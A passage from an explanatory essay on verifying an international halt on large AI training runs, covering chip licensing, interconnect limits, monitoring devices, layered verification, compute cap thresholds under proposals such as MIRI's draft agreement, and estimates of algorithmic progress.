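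Petrie estimated that chipmakers could add offline licensing to some existing chips within about a year through a firmware update. The chips would need to block unauthorised firmware, block a return to older versions, and have secure memory that keeps its contents when power is lost. Public documents suggested that Nvidia's H100 had all three features. Offline licensing is still a design. Petrie acknowledged that a firmware version would be vulnerable to physical attacks on the chip.

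A licence shows only that the regulator recently gave permission. It doesn't show whether a chip is being used for training or inference, so the regulator needs some other way to discover a violation before refusing to renew. Licensing has an advantage over monitoring when a country openly breaks an agreement and expels the inspectors. Monitoring devices can then only raise the alarm, but chips with monthly licences would stop working within a month unless the country could defeat the mechanism.

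The drawback is that this gives power to whoever holds the key. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a deal between the United States and China called Plan A. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the group's earlier scenario *AI 2027*, defends Plan A's chip rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (July 2026). Alexander says the chips would eventually carry software that lets either country stop them at any time. Either government could then threaten to switch off the other's AI services during an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan. Requiring both governments to agree would prevent that, but it would let a violator veto its own shutdown. A vote by several countries might be a workable compromise.

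Nvidia opposes any form of remote shutdown, arguing that kill switches and backdoors would give hackers a way into the chips and that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). A licence system written into a treaty would partly answer this objection because it would not be secret. But someone who stole the signing key could license forbidden work, and an attacker who stopped the regulator from issuing renewals could shut down many data centres at once.

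### Limits on links between chips

Inspectors could instead make training difficult by cutting the connections it needs. Plan A suggests physically removing the fast network that links racks in a data centre and capping the traffic on the slower one. Kimi K3 runs on 16 chips, which fit in one rack, so this would hardly affect ordinary inference. At 10 megabytes per second, sending one full update of a trillion-parameter model would take

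10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 10⁵ seconds,

or about 28 hours. Ordinary training needs to do this every few seconds.

Low-communication training is the obvious way around the limit. Participants in Covenant-72B compressed their updates 146-fold and exchanged them only once every 30 steps. With the same compression, an update for a trillion-parameter model at four bytes per parameter would be about 27 gigabytes and take 46 minutes to send. If the 30 steps took five minutes, the run would be about ten times slower than with fast links, and the data centre with 100,000 H100s would need three days to reach the MIRI limit instead of seven hours. The slowdown could be much larger, because Covenant-72B had only about 20 participants at a time and this data centre would have more than a thousand racks. Nobody has published a test at that scale.

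Plan A estimates that, at best, 0.1% of the world's computing power would remain unmonitored. If so, slowing training on monitored chips by more than a factor of 1,000 would achieve little, because violators could do just as well with the unmonitored chips. But a thousandfold slowdown would still let the large data centre reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 290 days. For a cap as low as MIRI's, cutting links can give inspectors more time but can't replace them.

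Plan A also proposes periodically wiping each rack's memory and reloading only an approved model, which would destroy most of a hidden run's progress. The wipe must be provable and happen at least daily, but current methods are too slow. In a first test by the engineering firm Amodo Design, wiping one rack took about a day and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Removing the storage drives from the racks might cut the time to under an hour.

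The great advantage of cutting links is that nobody has to trust the chips. An inspector can see that a cable is missing, and the owner reveals almost nothing about its models. However, this is still only a design, and the right traffic limit is unclear. A model that generates video or operates a computer by watching its screen needs far more bandwidth than one that answers in text, but any increase in the limit also helps violators.

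### A second processor to watch the chip

In 2025 Petrie and colleagues proposed a more ambitious device, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It has a small "guarantee processor" that monitors what an AI chip does, and a secure enclosure that protects both from tampering. The processor could add up the operations in a training run and stop the run at the legal limit, or allow only approved models to run. It could also sign a statement that a model was trained with less than a certain amount of computation, which a foreign government could check without seeing the model.

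Because the rules are software, governments could lower a compute cap without replacing the hardware. But whoever approves the updates can also change the rules for other purposes. Petrie and colleagues want the system to be fully open source so that rival governments can examine it, but those governments would also need to know that the factory followed the published design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), lists checking a scanned chip against its design among the unsolved research problems.

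FlexHEGs could verify more than any of the other controls here, because they could measure the quantity that a cap limits. But they are among the furthest from use. The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip, so they could not protect chips already in data centres.

### External monitors and repeated work

Governments could fit other devices to existing data centres. A network tap copies the data that passes between chips, and a computer checks it against the work the owner declared. Analogue sensors measure things like power use. If the declared work should have used only 80% of the electricity the chips consumed, inspectors will want to know what the rest was for. Both kinds of device are still at the research stage. They need to come from a source that both sides trust, and the owner must be unable to tamper with them.

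Electricity accounting would have to be very precise to enforce a low cap. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, a 1% error could hide the work of 1,000 chips, enough to exceed MIRI's limit sixfold in six months.

Inspectors can get a more exact check by repeating some of the work. The owner records each piece of work, such as one conversation with a model, and hands over a digital fingerprint that fixes the record without revealing it. The inspectors pick pieces at random, and a trusted computer runs them again. If the result doesn't match, the owner has given a false account. The inspectors don't have to repeat much. If they check one piece in a thousand, the chance of missing every one of 10,000 forged pieces is

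0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00005.

Ten thousand pieces would total only about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, a five-hundredth of MIRI's limit, even if each were a million-token conversation with a model that has 100 billion active parameters. Exact repetition requires software that always adds numbers in the same order, because otherwise chips give slightly different results. The AI company Thinking Machines estimates the overhead at about 5%.

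The main difficulty is deciding who owns the trusted computer. It needs the model's weights and the users' conversations, and neither the United States nor China will want to load those onto a machine the other controls. Physical isolation might reduce leaks to about a kilobit per second. At that rate, stealing a trillion-parameter model would take around 250 years, but a page describing a valuable training method could leak in under a minute.

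Inspectors would also need a way to tell that a program they repeated was inference. Checking it against a list of approved programs and weights would require them to see what is running. In 2026, Daniel Reuter and colleagues proposed a method that avoids this. The owner would split the work into small pieces, each of which must be reproducible from a frozen model, a small input and a limited amount of computation. A million-token conversation needs an input of about two megabytes, while a training step needs the current training state, which is millions of times larger. Inspectors could therefore rule out large training runs without reading the program, and the owner's own computers could do the repetition. It is not yet clear whether a violator could shrink a training run enough to fit within these limits.

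Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a computation was correct without revealing the data in it, might do better still. They currently take about a million times as much work as the computation itself, so an operator who set aside 0.1% of its computing power could prove only about one token in a billion. A violator could expect to produce around a billion false tokens, along with the working data attached to each, before being caught. At about 30 kilobytes per token, that comes to 30 terabytes, or about thirty full updates of a trillion-parameter model.

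### Six layers of verification

None of these controls is reliable enough alone. Baker and colleagues propose combining technical controls with evidence from people in six largely independent layers.

| Layer | What it would contribute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Records of the chip's activity for confidential analysis | One side may not trust the chip's supplier |
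| Network taps | Data exchanged between chips, to compare with declared work | Nobody has yet solved the analysis |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and similar measurements, combined with repeated work | Needs trusted computers and better estimates of normal use |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
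| National intelligence | Information from spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check it |

Several mediocre layers can add up to a good system. If each of the six layers had an independent 50% chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. But the layers will sometimes fail together. A government that can frighten engineers into silence weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, and it also controls the building where the taps and sensors are.

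Baker and colleagues based their assessment on existing research and 18 expert interviews. They found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified. But they warned that, until research advances substantially, states could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors. The layers that rely on people could provide some assurance sooner.

The scheme covers only the use of thousands of AI chips over several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. About 160 H100s can reach the MIRI agreement's cap in six months, so even a perfect version of the scheme would miss violations of that agreement. The scheme suits a cap of 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP much better.

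### Why inspectors have to be there first

It makes sense that MIRI's draft starts with inspectors who have physical access to the chips, because so few of these controls exist. Inspectors can remove cables, count chips, seal equipment and question staff without a new generation of hardware. They can install taps or update firmware later if these prove reliable.

The arrangement also deals with chips that are too old for built-in controls, which an inspector can check as easily as new ones. Governments can't add hardware features to the millions of chips already sold, but some of these chips could take an offline licence through an update. For others, external devices are the only technical option, and Baker and colleagues note that owners may have to replace chips that aren't secure.

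Owners can also refuse updates. A buyer who keeps a data centre off the internet can stay on old firmware indefinitely, and a chip without the licence check will run without a licence. This is a serious problem for export controls, because the exporting country may be unable to send anyone to inspect the site. Under a halt, the owner would have agreed to inspections, so inspectors could see the refusal and treat it as evidence. Baker and colleagues point out that states could presume that a refusal to cooperate is a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

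Physical attacks are harder to defend against. A state that holds a chip for months can open it under a microscope, extract its key or alter its circuits. With the key, it can make a cheap computer in the declared data centre answer location checks while the chip works elsewhere. The attack has to succeed on hundreds or thousands of chips to be useful for training, and surprise inspections could reveal the damage. These obstacles make the attack more difficult, but a well-funded state might find a method that works on every chip of the same design. Built-in controls are therefore a reasonable defence against a smuggler, but a poor one against a government unless people also monitor the data centre.

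On-site inspection also risks exposing secrets, since Chinese inspectors would walk past American companies' most valuable machines and American inspectors would walk past China's. Limiting inspectors to cables, seals and meters would protect more secrets, but they would learn less about the work the machines are doing.

### Surveillance and power

Alexander compares Plan A's chip rules, which some critics called Orwellian, to the American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. Controlled medicines remain cheap, although doctors and patients put up with a lot of paperwork and occasional shortages. Alexander guesses that the rules would move chips from about the middle of American industries in strictness of regulation to the 95th percentile.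 He also says that hardly anyone complained in January 2026 when the Trump administration required chipmakers to identify their customers, certify their physical security and have an outside laboratory test the chips.

Registration and inspection rules would probably apply to companies and universities rather than to people with laptops, because a cutting-edge AI chip costs around $40,000. Alexander concedes that Plan A would impose some wider burdens. It would ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030. If production of phones and computers grew to about twice its current level, governments might also have to tax them until manufacturers redesigned the chips to be useless for training AI.

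The comparison with drug regulation works less well for controls that act remotely. A regulator who wants to close a pharmacy has to send someone and can face a court, whereas one who controls chip licences can shut down thousands of users at once. Rerunning a sample of declared work also raises a privacy problem that drug rules don't have, because the samples include people's conversations with AI. Plan A calls for consumer AI services to keep no user data. That conflicts with keeping records for inspectors, unless the companies delete the records soon after each check and only the owner's computers read them.

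Alexander argues that not regulating AI also concentrates power, because one company or government may win the race to build superintelligence. Plan A is meant to prevent this by having companies publish their training methods, so that firms in several countries can keep up. But Alexander admits that a government could adopt the plan's ban on open-weight models without the publishing requirement. A complete halt carries a similar risk. Nobody could legally train a competitor, so the companies with the best closed models would keep their lead until the halt ended.

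The protections Baker and colleagues recommend include strict limits on what the monitoring devices can record, a rule that several parties must approve any enforcement action, and a restriction of verification to very large users. This last protection depends on how high the cap is. A high cap affects perhaps a few dozen companies, but the MIRI agreement applies to anyone with more than 16 H100s, or about $640,000 worth of chips. If better training methods force governments to lower the threshold further, the rules will reach many more people.

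## Where to set the compute cap and how fast it must fall

Premise 4 is that governments can lower the compute cap as fast as training becomes more efficient. How hard that is depends mainly on how much compute it would take to train a dangerous model today and how fast better methods and data reduce that amount. Nobody knows the current amount, and the usual estimates of the reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

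### Why the caps are in FLOP

Although a halt is meant to prevent dangerous capabilities, a cap on compute is more practical than a cap on capability. Developers can work out the FLOP of a training run beforehand from the size of the model and the amount of data, and inspectors can later check the figure against the number of chips and how long they ran. Developers find out what a model can do by testing it after training, which MIRI points out may be too late if the model is dangerous. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, add that tests miss any danger nobody has thought to test for. They also considered memory speed and the bandwidth between chips as measures, but found them too complex and variable for a clear legal trigger.

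The drawback of FLOP is that the same amount trains a better model every year. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes that companies compare models by their pre-training loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. This avoids part of the problem because a more efficient training method shows up as a lower loss, so a limit on loss would not need changing whenever someone found such a method. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who prefers loss to compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

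However, loss doesn't capture what happens after pre-training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki, Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) publishes the company's own loss curve but notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's figures show similar losses for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 although they came out almost three years apart, which suggests that nearly all the progress between them came from post-training and reasoning.

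Ivanov (2026) found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve...* that, among 19 open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a 95% range from 35% to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, a cap on loss would at most halve the pace of progress. Developers might also cheat the cap. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite loss but could still be extremely capable.

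A limit based on loss could work for a few companies that already share data and want to slow down together. It is less useful against someone who hides a training run, because inspectors can't measure the loss of a model they don't know exists, though they can estimate how many chips the run would need.

### The caps compared

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed give numbers: MIRI's agreement, the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (a 2025 plan by Miotti and colleagues), and *Keep the Future Human* by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Two of the four also forbid clusters above a certain speed.

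| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring for training above | Ban on clusters above | Licence or monitoring for clusters above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | None | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) |

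The second row is doubtful. Koopmanschap and Barten list 10²⁵ FLOP as a ban threshold, but Al Ramiah and colleagues, in their discussion of thresholds, mention it only as an example of a figure regulators use to trigger closer scrutiny.

Existing laws use similar thresholds for milder purposes. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and California's SB 53 defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶. A commenter on MIRI's explanation of its limits warned that 10²⁴ would look extreme beside these thresholds, but also thought lawmakers had chosen them for political feasibility rather than safety.

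The two highest caps, at 10²⁷ FLOP, allow about twice the computation used to train Grok 4, a 2025 model, but would probably still constrain the leading companies. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest runs would have passed 10²⁷ FLOP around the start of 2026.

Cluster limits support a compute cap by making it slow to violate. Running at full speed, the largest cluster that needs no licence under *A Narrow Path* would take more than 300 years to reach the amount of compute at which training is banned. The equivalent cluster would take 32 years under Aguirre's proposal and only two under MIRI's agreement. MIRI's time is the shortest because its cap is a thousand times lower than the other two, even though its cluster limit is by far the smallest.

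### Why MIRI's cap is below the frontier

MIRI mainly wants to prevent superintelligence, so it could have set its cap at the frontier. Someone worried about job losses would have more reason to set it lower, since even small improvements on current models could put people out of work.

MIRI went lower because nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take. Scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its training computation, don't help much because they assume fixed methods and data, and because a predicted loss doesn't show what the model will be able to do. MIRI compares continued scaling to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake. It accepts that a cap set too low would deprive the world of a great deal of useful AI.

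The cap also had to allow for delay. MIRI proposed it in 2025 and imagined the agreement taking effect one or two years later, when a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a better model than it could in 2025. The cap was slightly below the compute used to train open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

Much of that margin may already be gone. The AI company Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the computation, or around 10²³ FLOP. It then used ten times as much computation, for about $4 million, to train a model that predicted unseen text better than any base model available to download. So by September 2026, a training run of about the size MIRI would allow could produce a better base model than the best open-weight ones. The finished model wouldn't necessarily be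 better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, because that also depends on post-training.

A higher cap would be easier to enforce. MIRI notes that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000, but it gave this advantage little weight. It set the lower threshold, for monitoring, at 10²² FLOP so that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident.

MIRI describes the two thresholds as two bets. Inspectors would check that monitored runs use only methods that existed before the agreement, so the bet at 10²⁴ FLOP is that those methods can't produce superintelligence with that much compute. Nobody would check runs below 10²² FLOP, so a developer could secretly use new methods there. The second bet is that even illegally discovered methods can't produce superintelligence with 10²² FLOP. Neither bet covers hidden clusters, which could use new methods in larger runs.

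### How long a fixed cap lasts

Suppose a dangerous model would take *F* FLOP to train today, and the requirement falls *g*-fold every year. It reaches a cap of *C* after

t = log(F/C) ÷ log(g) years.

The table gives the number of years until somebody could train the model within each limit, assuming *F* is 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Limit | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
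| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's cap) | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 10²² FLOP (MIRI's threshold for monitoring) | 8.4 | 4.0 | 2.2 |

A cap of 10²⁷ would allow this model on the first day. If the true requirement were 10²⁷ instead of 10²⁶, every entry would grow by 2.1 years at the slow rate, one year at the middle rate and about seven months at the fast rate. Starting with a lower cap adds time in the same way, and at tenfold progress per year, each extra year requires a starting cap ten times lower.

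To keep the same safety margin, governments would have to lower the cap *g*-fold a year as well, or by about 9% a month at threefold progress, 17% at tenfold and 29% at sixtyfold. An annual review like the one in Miotti's 2023 treaty would be too slow at the highest rate unless the cap started at least 60 times below the danger level. The emergency power in MIRI's agreement, which lets one official change the thresholds for thirty days, is fast enough in principle.

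The official would still need to know how far to cut. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest testing models on a broad set of tasks and lowering the cap whenever one reaches a known score with less computation than any earlier model. This avoids the problem of unknown dangers, because the tests only have to measure efficiency. But the cap would fall only after someone had already made the gain, and a violator has no reason to submit a model for testing. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that the cap would need a substantial safety margin.

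### Estimates of algorithmic progress

The low estimate goes back to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which covers pre-training from 2012 to 2023. It starts from a scaling law for the loss *L* of a model with *N* parameters and *D* units of training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where *E* is the error that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then let every parameter and every unit of data count for more as time passes, so that the effective size of a model is

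N × e^(r(Y − Y₀))

in year *Y*, with a similar formula for data. Fitting the growth rates to real models shows how much less computation a given loss takes each year. The requirement halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall per year.

Several other sources give similar figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a 2025 guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about fourfold.

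The high estimate comes from Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's agreement, in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025). Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and included post-training. For each of several scores on Artificial Analysis's index, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less computation than any earlier model. The computation needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines.

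The individual lines ranged from a fall of about twofold a year to one of almost 30,000-fold, because some had only a handful of models. A critic in the comments suspected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had driven the result, since almost any later model would look efficient next to them. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell to 44. The critic withdrew the point but still considered the method unreliable.

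The critic had other reasons to think the estimate was too high. Developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, and reasoning models shift some of the computation from training to use. Still, the critic forecast that the computation needed for one particular score would fall about 13-fold in a year. Scher's forecast was 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a similar method and got estimates from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but warned that the method was unreliable. Ho, who led the 2024 study, now guesses tenfold too, and gives an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Companies often don't disclose how much computation they use for training, and benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend. One of Ho's papers assumed that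 every company had equally good methods at any given time, and a critic showed that this could have made its estimate up to nine times too fast.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 figure leaves out post-training, which has driven much of the progress since. Scher's estimate includes post-training and the benefits of distilling stronger models. Tenfold is a reasonable middle value, but a treaty should still work if the true figure is thirtyfold.

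### Which rate applies under a halt

Scher distinguishes catching up to the frontier from advancing it, and measured only catching up. Catching up is easier because the follower can train on a stronger model's outputs and knows that the goal is achievable. Nobody has built the dangerous model that a halt is supposed to prevent, so a violator has nothing to copy. The rate in the formula should therefore probably be lower than 60. The rate would jump if one violator succeeded and others could learn from the result.

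A halt might also slow progress by keeping training runs small. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many of the measured gains came from two changes that help more as models get larger. These were the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer that language models use today, and a better balance between model size and data. According to Ho's summary, the transformer was 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶, and extrapolating the curve to 10²³ gives more than 20,000 times. Companies were increasing their computation about fourfold a year over this period, so some of what looked like steady invention may have come from scaling up, and that part would stop if they stopped scaling.

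Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found slow progress at small scale. They trained models with each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data cut the computation needed 12-fold, and better methods cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year.

This would be good news for a halt, but it is far from certain. The experiments behind the transformer figures stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figure for 10²³ is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Magic's result is also evidence against it. Magic found very large gains at 10²³ FLOP, well within MIRI's cap, and says it worked on efficiency because it didn't have 100,000 chips.

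### The acceleration in 2026

Scher's data end in September 2025, and progress seems to have sped up since. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the losses that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. On the paper's logarithmic scale, loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After February 2026 it fell by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

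This doesn't give a value of *g*, because loss also falls when a company uses more computation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that the bend appeared because OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for two years, then used two years of accumulated research at once in the model it released around March 2026. OpenAI then did larger runs on chips it already had. If so, the earlier years understate the pace of research and the recent months overstate it. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the bend might be an artefact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text.

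A real acceleration would greatly shorten the life of a cap, because *g* compounds. Cotra's earlier calculation for Anthropic suggested that methods there are improving two to three times as fast as before. If the old pace was tenfold a year, doubling it gives 100-fold a year and tripling it gives 1,000-fold. The compute needed for the assumed model would then fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP in a year at double the pace, or eight months at triple. But Anthropic gets this pace by running AI researchers on huge numbers of chips, which inspectors could prevent under a halt.

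### The limit of 16 unmonitored chips

A cluster of 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach MIRI's compute cap. MIRI says a run that long would be unprecedented and thinks someone might detect it. One critic of the draft thought the 16-chip limit was far too strict, because the same cluster would need 1,981 years to match the largest training runs of 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The two figures assume different speeds. MIRI's works out at about 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip. That is an H100's full speed with 16-bit numbers, or half its full speed with less precise 8-bit numbers, which many developers now use for training. The critic assumed 16-bit numbers at half speed:

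5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (0.5 × 16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6.25 × 10¹⁰ seconds,

or 1,981 years. At MIRI's speed it would be about 1,000 years. Precision therefore accounts for only a factor of two, and the rest of the difference comes from a target 500 times larger.

The critic proposed allowing 64 chips instead, which would take about 50 years to reach the frontier even if methods became ten times as efficient. But Ho thinks methods most likely improve that much each year. After three years at that pace, a run that now takes 16 chips 1,981 years would take them about two years. If methods improved only threefold a year, it would still take 73 years, and if they improved sixtyfold, about three days.

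A violator could finish sooner by waiting for better methods before starting the run. If methods improve tenfold a year, the quickest plan is to wait three years and eight months and then train for five months, a total of 4.1 years. The total is about 8 years if progress is threefold a year and 2.4 if it is sixtyfold. Memory limits might add to these times, since 16 H100s can't hold everything needed to train a trillion-parameter model. Even so, the 1,981-year training time offers little protection unless research slows down a lot. The critic's 64 chips would be reasonable if a halt could hold the total improvement in methods to tenfold over several decades.

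### When the cap reaches ordinary computers

If the cap falls, the limit on unmonitored clusters has to fall with it, or violators will reach the cap sooner. The table shows how soon governments would have to start monitoring smaller machines to preserve MIRI's two years if they began lowering the cap from 10²⁴ FLOP immediately. The figures are based on a gaming card with a tenth of an H100's speed.

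| Hardware that reaches the cap in two years | Cap | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | At the start | At the start | At the start |
| One H100 | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 2.5 years | 1.2 years | 8 months |
| One gaming card | 6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 4.6 years | 2.2 years | 15 months |

Governments could perhaps register every H100, but Barnett thinks controlling compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer card were enough. By the last row, the cap would also fall below MIRI's monitoring threshold, so it would forbid training that MIRI meant to leave free for hobbyists.

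Gaming cards have little memory and could train only small models, so governments might safely wait longer than the table suggests. They also don't have to start lowering the cap at once if it begins well below the danger level. But they won't know how much margin they have, and a government that waits for proof may find that someone can already train a dangerous model under the cap.

### Whether superintelligence needs much computation at all

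Another commenter on MIRI's explanation thinks someone might be able to build superintelligence with only 10²⁰ FLOP, which takes a single H100 about 27 hours. No government could enforce a limit that low. The commenter concludes that a plan should start from what governments can enforce and not depend on preventing runs that small.

Developers have trained many models with more than 10²⁰ FLOP, and none was superintelligent, so building superintelligence with that little compute would take methods that nobody is known to have found. Until someone finds them, a cap still blocks AI companies' current approach, which relies on enormous amounts of computation. The commenter's advice also has a drawback, because a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is much easier to enforce than one of 10²⁴ but offers no protection if a dangerous model takes 10²⁶.

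The compute requirement could fall to 10²⁰ without a sudden breakthrough. Starting from the assumed 10²⁶, that would take about 13 years if the requirement fell threefold a year, six years at tenfold and a little over three at sixtyfold. Lowering the cap would stop working well before then, so a halt meant to last for decades can succeed only if governments also slow the progress itself.

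## Limits on research into more efficient AI

Halt advocates start with a narrow demand that people stop training models stronger than today's. Many also want to stop research that would make such training cheaper. This greatly widens the proposal, because it limits what scientists may study and publish as well as what companies may do with large data centres.

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but they think a halt would fail without it. One reason is that steady gains in efficiency would eventually let people train dangerous models on ordinary home computers. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

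Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed about 7.2-fold, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A jump might give governments very little warning that a cap was failing, while steady gains would give them plenty. They still worry that someone will find an alternative to deep learning, the training of large neural networks on which current AI relies. They think such an approach would probably need far less computation, so their chip controls would not stop it.

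### Brain-like AI on a gaming card

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that language models will never become superintelligent and that superintelligence will come from an algorithm more like the brain's. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a more or less uniform learning algorithm. The whole brain's design has to fit in the rather small genome, so the algorithm can't be very complicated. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and computers. Nobody knows how the cortex works, but researchers are trying to find out.

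Byrnes guesses that one gaming card would be enough to train a human-level system of this kind from scratch. A card with a tenth of an H100's speed, running for a whole year, performs only

10¹⁴ × 3.2 × 10⁷ ≈ 3 × 10²¹ FLOP,

which is less than a third of the level at which MIRI's monitoring would begin. He expects that tens of thousands of people or groups could train such a system once the method was known. He also thinks the method would need at most about 30 person-years of work to get from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence. Knowing what runs in every giant data centre would, in his view, be only marginally helpful.

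Byrnes doesn't use this to argue for limiting research. He fears work by people who experiment with small models and publish the results online. He calls regulating that "a hell of an ask" and thinks it too unlikely to be worth discussing. He also complains that campaigns against language models help researchers who want to replace these models, because they can present their own work as the safer alternative.

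Byrnes argued in 2025 that such a powerful algorithm could exist without anyone having found it yet, because an answer can look simple in hindsight and still take a long time to find. His example was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem that was still unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. But he also predicts that language models will remain ordinary research tools, comparable to a search engine. That prediction is hard to reconcile with METR's tentative finding that AI accounts for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. If language models can speed up research that much, they might also help find the algorithm he is worried about.

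The estimate that one gaming card would be enough is much less certain than the claim that a better algorithm exists. Byrnes bases the estimate largely on his own views about what the brain computes, and nobody can test it until someone builds such a system.

### Evidence that most gains needed scale

The history of language models gives some reason to think that better methods help less when computation is limited. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it could account for up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and a better balance between model size and data, the two changes that help more at larger scale. The other changes it tested gave less than a tenfold gain combined.

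Between 2017 and 2025, AI methods became about 21,400 times as efficient for developers who kept increasing their computation. For developers who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain was only 155-fold, and nearly all of it came from the switch to the transformer. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, concludes from these results that a hard cap on training would work better than MIRI assumed, so there is less need for a research ban.

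This conclusion calls for caution for several reasons. MIRI's cap is a million times higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so developers below it could already use many methods that do little at small scale. The figures also cover only pre-training. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, but finds no conclusive evidence. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that some improvements, such as better ways of encoding word order, help even very small models, and suggests that more discoveries like these could keep AI advancing under hardware controls.

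A method that helps mainly at large scale can still be discovered at small scale. A critic of this line of research pointed out that the three largest advances in one study were all first developed in tiny experiments. A researcher with a few chips might therefore find an advance comparable to the transformer without being able to show how good it was.

Byrnes accepts much of the evidence. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* he estimates that, apart from the transformer, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to perhaps tenfold. He infers that people quickly get close to the best possible version of a new idea, so a new kind of AI could become dangerous soon after its discovery. He doesn't think the comparison with language models is strong evidence, but their record can't refute a prediction about a different algorithm either. That record weakens MIRI's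 argument from steady progress and, if anything, strengthens the worry about sudden jumps, because a single invention produced most of the gains.

### What would be illegal

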